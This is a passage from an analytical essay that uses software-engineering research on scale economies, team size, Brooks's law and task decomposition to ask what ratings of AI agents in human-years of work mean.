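Putnam cited about 400 systems in a US Air Force collection as confirmation of the equation. The sample was large for the period, but Putnam was also selling estimates based on the model. The Shape of Code notes that the staffing curve behind the equation, Norden's model, applies only to projects of about two human-years or more, and that small projects usually keep the same number of people throughout.

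Data on team size offer a rough independent check. If effort rises with the inverse fourth power of the schedule, average team size (effort divided by time) rises with the inverse fifth power. For products of equal size, effort should then grow with team size to the power 0.8. COCOMO II's multipliers imply an exponent of about 0.5.

Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects*, found an exponent of 0.99 among 54 projects from the European Space Agency's database, and 0.74 among the 40 for which they could also adjust for reliability and hardware constraints. Taken at face value, these figures favour Putnam. An exponent of 0.99 would mean that larger teams saved almost no time.

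However, companies give difficult projects to larger teams. Suppose all projects of a certain size take two years, and the difficult ones get twice as many people. Effort is then exactly proportional to team size, even if no time is lost to coordination. Since these data can't show whether a project took more effort because it was difficult or because it was rushed, they don't confirm the fourth power or resolve the disagreement between Putnam's penalty and COCOMO II's. The 52% figure is best read as one model's prediction for moderate compression, and the savings that model predicts for very slow schedules deserve little trust.

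### Whether large projects are really less efficient

COCOMO's exponents above 1 match what most people in the industry believe, that effort grows faster than project size. The USC Center for Software Engineering gives two main reasons: more people have to communicate with each other, and each part of a large system needs extra work to design and test its connections to the rest. But effort could also grow more slowly than size, because setting up tools, standards and reporting takes about as much work for a small project as for a large one.

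Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, tried to reconcile the two views by proposing that productivity rises with project size up to a certain point and then falls. Briand and colleagues report that Banker and Kemerer found evidence of both economies and diseconomies of scale across nine data sets, but that the most productive size varied widely. When they tried the same method on their own projects, they found no such optimum.

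Barbara Kitchenham, a British software engineering researcher, had meanwhile examined twelve data sets and found that most of the exponents could not be distinguished from 1. *The question of scale economies in software* (Kitchenham, 2002) explains that researchers had reached opposite conclusions from much the same data largely because their methods differed.

Larger databases have not settled the question. Many of the later studies use records from the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), a nonprofit that collects project data from companies. It measures size not in lines of code but in function points, which count the inputs, outputs and files a program handles for its users. Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi (2018), in *An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity*, analysed 989 new developments and 1,570 enhancements of existing software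 from this database. They could not fit a statistically significant model to either group as a whole, so they split the projects by programming language and other features.

| Projects | Number | Exponent on size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| European space and military (Briand and colleagues) | 64 | 0.73 | about 0.57–0.89 |
| New software in Java (Lavazza and colleagues) | 107 | 0.77 | 0.66–0.88 |
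| New software in Visual Basic (Lavazza and colleagues) | 131 | 0.88 | 0.78–0.98 |
| New software in C (Lavazza and colleagues) | 40 | 1.03 | 0.84–1.23 |
| Enhancements in PL/I (Lavazza and colleagues) | 123 | 1.19 | 1.03–1.35 |

The counts for Lavazza and colleagues include outliers that they removed before fitting, among them 21 of the Java projects. The median new development in their data took 3,226 hours, or about 1.6 human-years, and the largest took 67 human-years. People now argue about AI ratings in this range, so the disagreement can't be explained by the projects being too small.

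Most published exponents are below 1. In *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a survey of twelve studies with exponents from 0.66 to 1.49, eight of them below 1. They argue that the usual method would produce exponents below 1 even if large projects were no more efficient than small ones.

Researchers normally fit a line that predicts the logarithm of effort from the logarithm of size, and the slope of the line is the exponent. This method assumes that they know each product's size exactly, but two trained people who count the function points of the same program typically differ by about 12%. Random errors like these spread out the measured sizes, which flattens the line and lowers the estimated exponent.

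One can also fit the line the other way round, predicting size from effort. Errors in the effort figures then flatten that line, and a flatter line in this direction implies a *higher* exponent for effort. If *r* is the correlation between the two logarithms and *s* their standard deviations, the two exponents from the same data are:

$$b_{\text{usual}} = r\,\frac{s_{\text{effort}}}{s_{\text{size}}}, \qquad b_{\text{reversed}} = \frac{1}{r}\,\frac{s_{\text{effort}}}{s_{\text{size}}}$$

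The two methods agree only if size and effort are perfectly correlated. Jørgensen and Kitchenham simulated 3,000 projects in which effort was exactly proportional to size, then added random errors of about 10% to both. The usual method gave an exponent of 0.80, a strong economy of scale, while the reversed method gave 1.25, a strong diseconomy. The methods led to the same conclusion for only two of ten real data sets, probably because those two were too small to show either effect. In another data set, reversing the method turned a significant economy of scale into a significant diseconomy.

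Leaving out small projects makes the bias worse. When Jørgensen and Kitchenham dropped the lowest-effort quarter of their simulated projects, the exponent fell to 0.55. Real databases often leave out small projects too, because companies rarely report jobs that take only a few days.

This criticism weakens the evidence for exponents below 1 more than the evidence for those above it. Measurement error pushes the usual estimate down, so it can explain why Java projects seem to show economies of scale but not why PL/I enhancements show the reverse. Other distortions, such as leaving out a variable that affects effort and also varies with size, can push the estimate up or down. Jørgensen and Kitchenham conclude that nobody should use these exponents to decide whether economies of scale exist, and suggest controlled experiments or close study of how people spend their hours on large and small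 projects.

One such variable is team size, which Comstock, Jiang and Davies included in their model of the ISBSG data in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*. Lavazza and colleagues report that the model showed a strong economy of scale for project size and a similar diseconomy for team size.

ISBSG's *The Impact of Team Size and Software Size on Project Delivery Rate* (2010) shows the same pattern. It compares the hours per function point in 508 projects with the typical figure for the same platform and programming language. For products of up to 200 function points, the median team of one to four people used 6.7 fewer hours per function point than typical, and the median team of nine or more used 11 more. The larger teams' excess shrank as products grew, and for products of more than 1,000 function points they used 4.8 fewer hours per function point than typical.

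On this evidence, people lose efficiency by working in larger teams, not by building larger products. That would fit the common belief in diseconomies of scale, because large products usually come with large teams. But the comparison has the same weakness as the European space data. A small product that kept nine people busy almost certainly used many hours per function point, whatever the reason. This can distort the estimated effect of product size. When Briand and colleagues include team size in their equation, the exponent for product size drops to 0.39, which would mean that the same team could build a product ten times as large with only two and a half times the effort, a result no experienced manager would plan on.

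### "Ten times as much human work"

Suppose an AI company announces that its new model can do ten times as much human work as the last one, meaning projects that take people ten times the effort. How much larger a product can it build? If effort grows with size to the power *E*, the answer is 10 to the power 1/*E*:

| Exponent | Source of the exponent | Growth in product size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Java projects, Lavazza and colleagues | 20 times |
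| 1.00 | No economy or diseconomy of scale | 10 times |
| 1.05 | COCOMO, organic | 9.0 times |
| 1.15 | COCOMO II, large project | 7.4 times |
| 1.20 | COCOMO, embedded | 6.8 times |
| 3.00 | Putnam, with a fixed deadline | 2.2 times |

An exponent above 1 also means that the same effort produces less code in one large product than in several small ones. By COCOMO's embedded equation, a 10,000-line product takes 57 person-months, so ten unrelated products of that size take 571 person-months, or 48 human-years. A single product that takes 571 person-months has only 68,000 lines. Both are "ten times as much human work", but an AI building the ten products only has to do the original job ten times, while an AI building the single product has to make all the parts of a system nearly seven times as large fit together.

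The effort for the single product also includes overhead. At the small product's rate of 5.7 person-months per thousand lines, 68,000 lines would take 389 person-months. The remaining 182, almost a third of the total, are overhead from working at a larger scale. A rating in human-years includes those months even if the AI had no colleagues to consult or meetings to attend.

The exponent also affects the apparent speed of progress. If the amount of human work an AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, the size of the product it can build doubles every 3.6 × *E* months, which is 4.3 months with an exponent of 1.2 and 2.8 months with the Java exponent of 0.77. However, METR's doubling time is based on how long tasks take one person working alone, while all of these exponents come from projects that companies mostly staffed with teams. The project databases don't record how solo time grows with the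 size of a product.

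## What it costs to divide work among more people

The harder a job is to divide, the more a team's total effort exceeds the time one person would need. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks drew on his experience managing the development of IBM's OS/360, one of the largest software projects of the 1960s, to argue against measuring the size of a job in person-months. He pointed out that a project's cost is proportional to the number of people times the number of months, but its progress is not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to talk to each other.

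Brooks distinguished four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Example | What happens as people join |
|---|---|---|
| Divides, with no communication | Picking cotton | Twice as many people take half the time |
| Does not divide | Bearing a child | The time stays the same |
| Divides, but the workers have to communicate | Translating a long book | The time falls, but doubling the team does not halve it |
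| Divides into parts that all affect each other | Building a large software system | The time falls at first, then rises |

METR's rule for what counts as a single task excludes cotton picking and admits debugging, which Brooks considered sequential.

### Where the extra hours go

Everyone who joins a project has to learn its technology, its goals and the plan of work. A team can't divide this learning among its members, so if it takes each person a month, a team of ten spends ten person-months on it in total. Newcomers also take up their teachers' time, and people who leave take their knowledge with them. Tarek Abdel-Hamid, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, built a computer simulation of software projects that includes these effects. In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, he found that the rates at which people leave, arrive and learn the job can raise a project's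 cost and duration by as much as 40–60%.

Communication can grow faster than the team. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 possible lines of communication and fifty people have 1,225. This is an upper limit, since companies organise people so that most pairs never need to talk. If fifty people work in ten groups of five, and only the group leaders talk across groups, 145 lines are enough, but most people then know little about what the other groups are doing.

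Programmers spend a lot of time talking. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) cites a study in which developers averaged 75 minutes of unplanned conversation a day, about 16% of an eight-hour day. On another, eight-month project, meetings and work discussions took about half of people's time in the first month and a tenth in the last.

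The parts then have to work together. As a rule of thumb, Brooks allotted a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing, with half of the testing reserved for the complete system. A lone programmer also has to test, but two programmers can make different, equally reasonable assumptions about, say, the order of day and month in a date, and not find out until the end. Herbsleb and Grinter's case study of a project spread over several sites found that joining the components was the hardest part.

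The critical path, the chain of steps that must be done in order, also limits how much time adding people can save. If this chain takes 400 hours of a 2,000-hour job, no team can finish the job in under 400 hours. If the other 1,600 hours can be done at the same time as the chain, five people are enough to reach that limit, with one working through the chain and the other four doing 400 hours each. If the chain has to come first, as when someone must settle the design before anyone can build on it, *n* people need at least 400 + 1,600/*n* hours.

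The table below shows the case where the chain comes first. It also adds time for communication, on the invented assumption that each person spends ten hours in total talking with each colleague. The effort figures exclude time spent waiting for the chain to finish.

| People | Lines of communication | Calendar time without communication | Calendar time with communication | Effort with communication |
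|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 5 | 10 | 720 hours | 760 hours | 2,200 hours |
| 10 | 45 | 560 hours | 650 hours | 2,900 hours |
| 13 | 78 | 523 hours | 643 hours | 3,560 hours |
| 50 | 1,225 | 432 hours | 922 hours | 26,500 hours |

A team of thirteen finishes soonest. Fifty people take longer than five because each of them spends 490 hours talking to the others. The same job counts as one human-year if one person does it, 1.45 if ten people do it and 13 if fifty do. The last figure is extreme because it assumes all 1,225 pairs talk, but the total work would still grow with the size of the team if fewer pairs did.

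### Adding people to a late project

Brooks's law, the best-known claim in the book, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In Brooks's example, a manager estimates a job at twelve person-months and assigns three people to it for four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. If the manager underestimated only that quarter, nine person-months remain, and the three people will finish a month late.

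Suppose the manager brings in two more people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. Only two people make progress that month, which leaves seven person-months of work for a team of five. They need another 1.4 months and finish at month 4.4, which is late but earlier than month five, when the original three would have finished alone. Dividing the job again and testing the result would have to add more than three person-months to push the project past month five. Brooks expected this extra work to cancel the gain, but didn't estimate its size, and admitted to "oversimplifying outrageously" in stating the law.

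Adding people increases the total effort even if the project finishes sooner. The original team would have spent 15 person-months, while the enlarged team spends 18 even if it loses time only to training.

In simulations for their 1991 book *Software Project Dynamics*, Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick similarly found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. A simulation can run the same project with and without the new staff, which no company can do, but its results depend on what the researchers assume about training and communication. *The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) did apply the model to the staffing of an actual project.

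Managers often add people anyway. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999) cites a British study of projects that had exceeded their planned schedule or budget by more than 30%, in which about half of the managers added people. QSM, Putnam's estimation company, found in its records that projects with large teams did not, on the whole, take notably longer than average. Large teams helped small projects somewhat to deliver on a normal schedule, but this advantage disappeared at 100,000 lines of code. Team size affected cost and quality much more than schedule. These comparisons test Brooks's law only indirectly, because a project with a large team may not have added anyone late.

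Other research on team size has mostly found the same pattern. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) summarises one review that began with 121 publications and found that larger teams were slightly less productive, and another of 99 publications that found a moderate effect. As with the ISBSG records, this may be partly because companies give difficult projects to larger teams.

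### The dispute over open-source teams

Open-source projects keep much more detailed records, and anyone can download the code along with every past change and the name of whoever made it. Two research groups at ETH Zurich used such records from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, analysed 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and counted the people active in each window and the changes they submitted. On average, output grew as the number of active people to the power 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied its output by about 2.5.

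Output in open-source projects may grow quickly as people join because one contribution can set off others, for example when someone notices a bug in a colleague's new code and fixes it. Another possible reason is that a few people do most of the work in these projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the second reason is the main one, nobody becomes more productive by having colleagues.

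Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer studied 58 popular projects with more than 580,000 submitted changes. They measured output by the number of characters changed and counted anyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as an active team member. Output per active member was proportional to team size to the power −0.36, so doubling the team cut output per person by 22%. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) replied that the gains they had found fade once 30 to 50 people are active, and that Scholtes's group had chosen only projects with more than 50 developers.

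If the choice of projects explained the disagreement, each group's method should have given the opposite answer on the other group's projects. Gut and Goldman tried this. The table shows in how many projects output grew faster than the team:

| | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The answer depended much more on the method than on the projects, and Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's group had apparently kept only statistically significant slopes, which tends to remove slopes near zero. Scholtes's method was sensitive to the first months of a project, probably because some projects arrived on GitHub with a lot of existing code, so a tiny team seemed to have written it all at once. The share of projects with faster-than-proportional growth differed by 99 percentage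 points between the two studies. When Gut and Goldman corrected both biases and applied both methods to all the projects, the difference fell to 49 points.

How a team is defined may explain some of the remaining difference. In the week before a release, more people are active and each probably does more, so counting only the people active that week makes large groups look more productive than they are. Counting everyone active in the past 295 days has the opposite bias, because it includes people who fixed one thing and left.

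In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues (2022) studied 201 projects, chosen to cover team sizes from 2 to 1,711 people. Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures they used, which included the number of submitted changes and the complexity of the code. After adjusting for how many colleagues' code each person edited and how much of the editing was on other people's code, they found that doubling the team cut output per person by 22–30%.

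Without the adjustments, the coefficients imply a fall of 13–21%. These lower figures seem more relevant to the effect of dividing work, because people in a larger team naturally have more colleagues whose code they can edit.

Gote and colleagues also show how a study could find the opposite by mistake. In their data, people who edit the code of many colleagues produce more, and in small teams, people edit the code of more colleagues as the team grows. A sample of mostly small projects can therefore show output per person rising with team size, even though it falls among teams with similar patterns of collaboration. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, may have contributed to the dispute, but Gut and Goldman's comparison suggests that the choice of projects was not the main cause.

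In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated Gote and colleagues' main analysis on ten projects, using four programs to extract the data. Output per person fell with team size whichever program they used. The measures of collaboration varied much more between programs, and the link between productivity and the number of collaborators was negative with one program and positive with the other three. The evidence that output per person falls as open-source teams grow is therefore fairly good, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

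It is also unclear how much of the fall is due to coordination. Large open-source projects attract many volunteers who contribute very little, which lowers the average even if nobody works more slowly. Scholtes's group still found a fall after leaving out people who contributed only once, but the remaining contributors are hardly comparable to a full-time, paid team.

### Work split between sites

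Herbsleb and Mockus studied records of requested software changes in two departments of Lucent, a telecommunications company. In one department, changes took about 5 days on average when they involved a single site and 12.7 days when they involved several. In the other, the averages were 7 and 18 days. Staff in the first department reported about as many delays in getting information or decisions from their own site as from other sites, but the delays averaged 0.9 days within a site and 2.4 days between sites.

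*An Empirical Study of Global Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2001) found that cross-site work needed more people than single-site work, even when the changes were of equal size and complexity. Changes with more people also took much longer, so the number of people someone has to consult may explain much of the delay in cross-site work. Quality seems to suffer less. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared parts of Windows Vista that came from one site with parts that came from several, and found a negligible difference in how often they failed.

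Such delays probably add more calendar time than effort, since people waiting for an answer can often work on something else.

### Ten human-years by one person or by ten

In a year, ten people can write about ten times as many unrelated programs as one person, but they get hardly any further along a single chain of debugging steps. For work that divides as well as the average open-source project, Gote and colleagues' unadjusted coefficients imply that ten people produce 4.6 to 6.3 times as much as one person in the same time.

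Ten human-years of team effort can therefore equal anywhere from one to ten years of solo work. An AI that built the open-source product in one long run would have done ten human-years of work measured against the team's effort, and about five measured against a single programmer's. The invoicing system from earlier took four people a third more effort than it would have taken one person, which is at the low end of the 32–60% increase that the open-source estimates imply for a team of four.

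The one person's productivity also matters. Brooks cites an experiment in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. Judging by the open-source data, that difference is larger than the one between one person's work and a team of ten's.

### Jobs that one person could not do

Some jobs are too large for one person. Brooks estimated that OS/360 took about 5,000 human-years between 1963 and 1966, with over 1,000 people at the peak. By his calculation, ten excellent people would have needed ten years to build it, by which time the system might have been obsolete. He generously assumed that they would be seven times as productive as mediocre programmers, and that having so few people to coordinate would make them seven times more productive again. On the same assumptions, one such person would have needed a century.

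A job can also require more knowledge than one person has. At Lucent, people who lacked the expertise to complete a change had to find colleagues who had it. Suppose a new device needs a year's work from a chip designer, a year's work from a programmer, and a fifth of a year for coordination, for a total of 2.2 human-years. If the chip designer worked alone and needed three years to learn to program well enough, the device would take five years. The team would then need less than half the effort of one person, whereas the invoicing team needed a third more than one person.

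Nobody could finish a job like OS/360 alone, so no amount of money could buy a single-person baseline for it. The 5,000 human-years can only measure the team's effort.

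## Whether a project of several years is a collection of short tasks

OS/360 took about 5,000 human-years, but its builders finished it in roughly three calendar years, so nobody did a task on it that lasted longer than that. If all large projects are like this, an AI could do years of work by completing tasks of a week or two, provided that someone could divide the project into such tasks and put the results together.

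### Cotra's argument

Cotra made the case for this view in March 2026 by comparing software jobs of different lengths. Fixing one failing test takes about an hour and is nearly impossible to split, because each step depends on everything before it. A simple browser game takes about a day and has separate parts, such as the graphics and the rules, but they keep affecting each other, so one person working alone would probably still build it fastest.

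A month-long job can be split between people. If the job is an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the page that tracks the stock. Managers nearly always break jobs of several human-years into milestones and spread them over a team. Cotra concludes that very few tasks inherently take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug inherently takes an hour. A school test with 100 questions is really 100 tasks of thirty seconds each, and Cotra suggests that most software projects of many person-months may similarly be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. One possible exception Cotra gives is a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year before the breakthrough.

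If an extreme version of this is true, AI agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks should be able to make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would work as managers, spending their 80 hours dividing the current goal into pieces for other agents to complete. All of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project.

A project of ten human-years takes 20,000 hours, which is 250 pieces of 80 hours each. If one manager can plan, assign and combine ten pieces in 80 hours, the project needs 25 managers for the workers, three for those managers, and one at the top. These 29 managers add 2,320 hours, or about 12%. A project ten times as large needs only one more layer of managers, and nobody at any level does a task longer than 80 hours.

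The weak point is the manager at the top, who has to divide ten human-years of work in two weeks. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project precisely enough for people with no sense of the whole to carry it out might itself take two months. That is a third of the schedule, the same share Brooks set aside for planning. If the proportion held at every size, an agent limited to 80-hour tasks could only split jobs of up to 240 hours, or six weeks, and splitting the ten-human-year project would take more than three years.

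Several agents could perhaps also share the work of dividing the project into parts, but at that stage nobody knows which parts will affect each other. Cotra still thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for many software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more plans and documentation than human teams do. A colleague of Cotra's used the same reasoning to suggest rating tasks by how long they would take a team instead of one person.

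### Newman's two projects

Steve Newman, one of the three programmers behind what became Google Docs, had argued the opposite in late 2025 in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, on the blog Second Thoughts. Newman compares two projects from personal experience, one about a hundred times the size of the other.

In 2005, Newman and two friends built Writely, the first version of Google Docs, in about four months, or about one person-year of work. Newman wrote the server that stored the documents, and the other two wrote the toolbar and the web page that tied everything together. Some parts were hard, such as merging changes when several people edited a document at once, but all three could keep the entire system in their heads and dealt with problems as they came up.

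In 2011, Newman founded Scalyr, whose software searched huge amounts of log data to find faults in web applications. Dozens of engineers worked on it over ten years, for a total of roughly 100 person-years. This project involved kinds of work that Writely had not:

- The system ran on thousands of servers, and the engineers could not keep up by fixing faults one at a time. Someone had to look through a month of faults, notice what many of them had in common, and find one safe change that would prevent them all.
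- Halfway through, the largest customer left. After months of discussion, the company decided that its real advantage was processing data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea. It then spent several years building on that advantage.
- Small changes to the code could slow down the whole system. To find out why, the engineers had to work out which few points in it were worth recording data about, since recording everything would have produced too much to handle.

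None of this work is part of the product, so a plan that lists the product's parts would leave it out. Newman also points out that a programmer who finishes a subtask has learned something as well as written code. Twenty small hints from different parts of a project may eventually add up to a reason to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each subtask and then loses its memory, nobody can put those hints together.

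Newman concludes that the skills sufficient for a project of one person-year will not be enough for one of 100 person-years, and may even get in the way. Two projects are little evidence for this, and they differ in more than size. After four months, Writely was an early test version, whereas Scalyr was a business that had to keep its customers happy for a decade. A project of 100 person-years with fixed requirements might never need a change of strategy.

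Most of Newman's examples also depend more on long experience than on long tasks. An engineer who has worked on a system for years might need only an afternoon to spot the pattern behind a month of faults. Whether written records could give that experience to an agent that wasn't there may depend on the field. A commenter on Newman's essay who does research on language models wrote that projects in that field usually last three or four months, that even major ones rarely last more than nine, and that the longest are easy to split into smaller parts.

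At the recent pace of progress, the two views differ by about three and a half years on when agents could complete projects of 100 human-years. An agent with a 50% horizon of one working week has an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, if the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found still holds. Raising that to 80 hours would take three or four more doublings, or about a year. If the extreme version of Cotra's argument is right, projects of 100 human-years would become feasible at that point. If agents have to master tasks of every length in turn, they would need another eleven doublings to get from 80 hours to 100 human-years.

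### What makes the parts of a job separable

Large size does not by itself prevent people from splitting a job. In slides from 2017, the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein quotes the legal scholar Yochai Benkler on this point. Benkler, writing about volunteer projects like Wikipedia, argued that their limits are how well the work divides, how small the pieces are and how much effort it takes to combine them, not the total cost or complexity.

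The best-known account of how to divide software well is David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which divides the same small program in two ways. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and rotates each one so that every word comes first in turn. It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so "History of tea" also appears under "of" and "tea".

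Most programmers would write a separate part, or module, for each step: reading the lines, rotating them, alphabetising them and printing them. Parnas called this dividing by flowchart. The modules pass tables of data to each other, so everyone who writes a module has to know exactly how the tables are laid out. Parnas proposed instead that each module hide one design decision from the others. For example, only the storage module would depend on how the lines are kept in memory. The rest of the program would call that module to get, say, the third letter of the second word in line five.

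Parnas then listed five decisions that someone might later want to change, and worked out which modules would have to change with them:

| Decision to change | Divided by flowchart | Divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Reading | Reading |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Storage |
| Packing characters four to a unit of memory | Every module | Storage |
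| Keeping an index of the rotated lines, not the lines themselves | Rotating, alphabetising, printing | Rotating |
| Alphabetising everything in one go | Alphabetising, printing | Alphabetising |

Both ways of dividing the work can produce exactly the same program. How separable the tasks are therefore depends on how someone chose to divide them, and nobody can tell this from the program or its solo time. The choice also affects how soon people can start working separately. If the work is divided by flowchart, all the groups must first agree on the format of the tables, a step Parnas considered a major part of the job. If it is divided by hidden decisions, they only have to agree on the requests each module will handle.

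To hide the right decisions, the designer has to guess which ones will change. Parnas got one guess wrong when he specified that the rotating module would supply its lines in a fixed order, which nobody needed and which ruled out some simpler designs. He noticed this only in hindsight, even though a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two. Dividing a project of several years takes far more foresight, which supports Cotra's worry that dividing the work may be the hard part.

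The way people are organised also affects the design. Melvin Conway, an American programmer, argued in 1968 that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication, an idea now known as Conway's law. In one of his examples, a company assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. An AI manager could make the same mistake by splitting a job into twenty pieces because it has twenty agents available.

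Some of the knowledge a project depends on never gets written down. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, described in 1985 how one group of programmers took over another group's compiler to extend it. They had the code, full documentation and advice from the original group, but they proposed additions that would have spoiled the design. The original programmers saw at once how to get the same results within it. Naur concluded that programmers' understanding of a program is the main thing they produce, and that documents cannot fully replace it. Cotra's plan relies on records to replace that understanding, although an agent can read and write far more of them than Naur's programmers could.

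### Experiments with small pieces

The nonprofit Ought ran a research project, *Factored Cognition*, on whether people can solve hard problems through small contributions, each from someone who doesn't know the big picture. In late 2018, Ought tested a simple version with a programming relay. The first player worked for ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle that required some code, then passed the notes and code to a second player, who had never seen them. The relay continued until someone found the answer. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a puzzle.

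The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one puzzle in turn, and a mistake in one line of code was never fixed because nobody could find it in a ten-minute turn. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The relay worked better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

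The result of four out of 40 is less poor than it sounds, because the players spent only 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per puzzle, so many puzzles got no more time than a single slow player would have needed. Cotra also considers tasks of about this length almost impossible to split. The relay is good evidence that handovers greatly hinder work when the pieces are tiny, but very weak evidence about whether a year of work can be divided into weeks.

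Researchers at Stanford had more success with longer tasks and a plan. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hired designers and programmers online, most of them strangers to each other, to turn a sketch of a party-planning app into a working prototype. Three teams received a plan that divided the job into six linked tasks of a few hours each and specified what each task should produce for the next. Three other teams had the same tools but organised themselves.

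The teams with a plan needed 13 hours of work on average, and the self-organised teams nearly 24. Some members of the self-organised teams invented work while they waited for colleagues, and some did the steps in an unhelpful order, such as testing the rough mockup with users but never the finished software. Even the slowest team with a plan beat the fastest team without one, which gives a *p*-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with three teams on each side. But the 13 hours don't include the time the researchers spent writing the plan beforehand, following a standard design process.

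When the group tried the same method on more open-ended projects, it kept failing because nobody could work out all the tasks in advance. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, in *Flash Organizations* (2017), therefore let people change the plan as they went along. Three leaders each received a budget and six weeks. One built an app that let ambulance crews send reports ahead to the hospital, another made a storytelling card game, and the third built a website for planning workshops at a consulting firm. Any worker could propose new tasks, new roles or a different team structure, and someone higher up approved or rejected the change.

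All three projects succeeded, and outside experts rated the results as acceptable. The 93 workers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours, so each project took about half a human-year. The median task took about three hours. Of these experiments, this one provides the best evidence that people can do a fairly large, open-ended job in short pieces.

It also shows how much work splitting a project can take. The organisations changed their plans 566 times, or once for every six hours of work. The ambulance app's leader showed a prototype to users and learned that the design could not handle the most serious injuries, so the team had to add 15 tasks. The card game's leaders hired twelve poets to write a verse for each card. Even though that job seems easy to divide, they then had to hire another poet to give all the verses the same tone.

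The leaders kept rehiring the same people, who already knew the project, although they could have hired someone new for every task. Valentine and colleagues expect their method to suit new projects better than work that relies on years of familiarity, such as changes to Google's enormous codebase. Their study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether an ordinary team would have needed fewer hours.

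Other researchers have cut programming into even smaller pieces, called microtasks, which usually take less than 15 minutes. In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), a crowd completed 350 microtasks and produced a small program of 13 functions with only four defects. But a client had already specified the requests the program should accept and the responses it should give. In an earlier test of microtasks, twelve people spent just over 14 hours in total on a game of checkers and didn't finish it.

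Aghayi and LaToza (2022), in *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*, tested the effect of splitting programming into such small pieces. They randomly assigned 28 developers either to work alone in the usual way or to join a crowd of seven that worked on microtasks. Everyone had four hours to write parts of an online shop. Newcomers to the crowds made their first contribution after 44 minutes on average, compared with 164 minutes for those working alone. Each crowd of seven got 5.76 times as much done as one developer, and code quality was about the same.

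That is better than in open-source projects, where Gote and colleagues' unadjusted estimates imply that seven people produce 3.6 to 4.7 times as much as one. But Aghayi and LaToza didn't count the effort of designing the program so that it could be split into microtasks, and they tested only writing new code, not maintaining it. If preparing the split took a third of the total effort, as in Cotra's guess about the six-month project, most of the advantage over open-source teams could disappear.

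### Work that may be long by nature

Learning is the most obvious candidate. Aghayi and LaToza cite studies in which developers still knew a project only shallowly after four months and needed up to three years to become fluent in it. They also cite an average stay of about two years at companies such as Amazon and Google. If these figures are right, many programmers at such companies leave before they fully understand the software they work on, yet the software survives. So a large project doesn't need any one person to understand all of it for its whole duration. It may still need people whose time on it overlaps, so that newcomers can ask questions, which the players in Ought's relay couldn't do.

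A long search for an idea can be one short task repeated many times. Suppose that each attempt to prove a theorem takes a week and has a 1 in 50 chance of working, regardless of the other attempts. One mathematician would need about a year on average, but fifty working at the same time would have a 64% chance of proving it in the first week. Extra people would help much less if each failure showed what to try next, because each attempt would then depend on the earlier ones.

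Even then, people can share a search if they write down what they learn. In the Polymath project, mathematicians worked on research problems together in the comments of a blog. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* reports that Timothy Gowers, who started the project, thought the comments might be the first full record of how people solved a serious research problem, including the false starts. Published proofs normally leave these out, so anyone working on a similar problem may have to repeat them.

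Waiting for real-world results takes calendar time but hardly any effort, so it adds almost nothing to a rating in human-years. If a company must wait a year to see whether customers renew their contracts, neither a larger team nor a faster AI can get the answer sooner. The wait also limits how far ahead anyone can plan, because the answer may change the remaining tasks. The ambulance app's 15 extra tasks arose only after users had tried the prototype, and Scalyr changed its strategy only after losing its largest customer.

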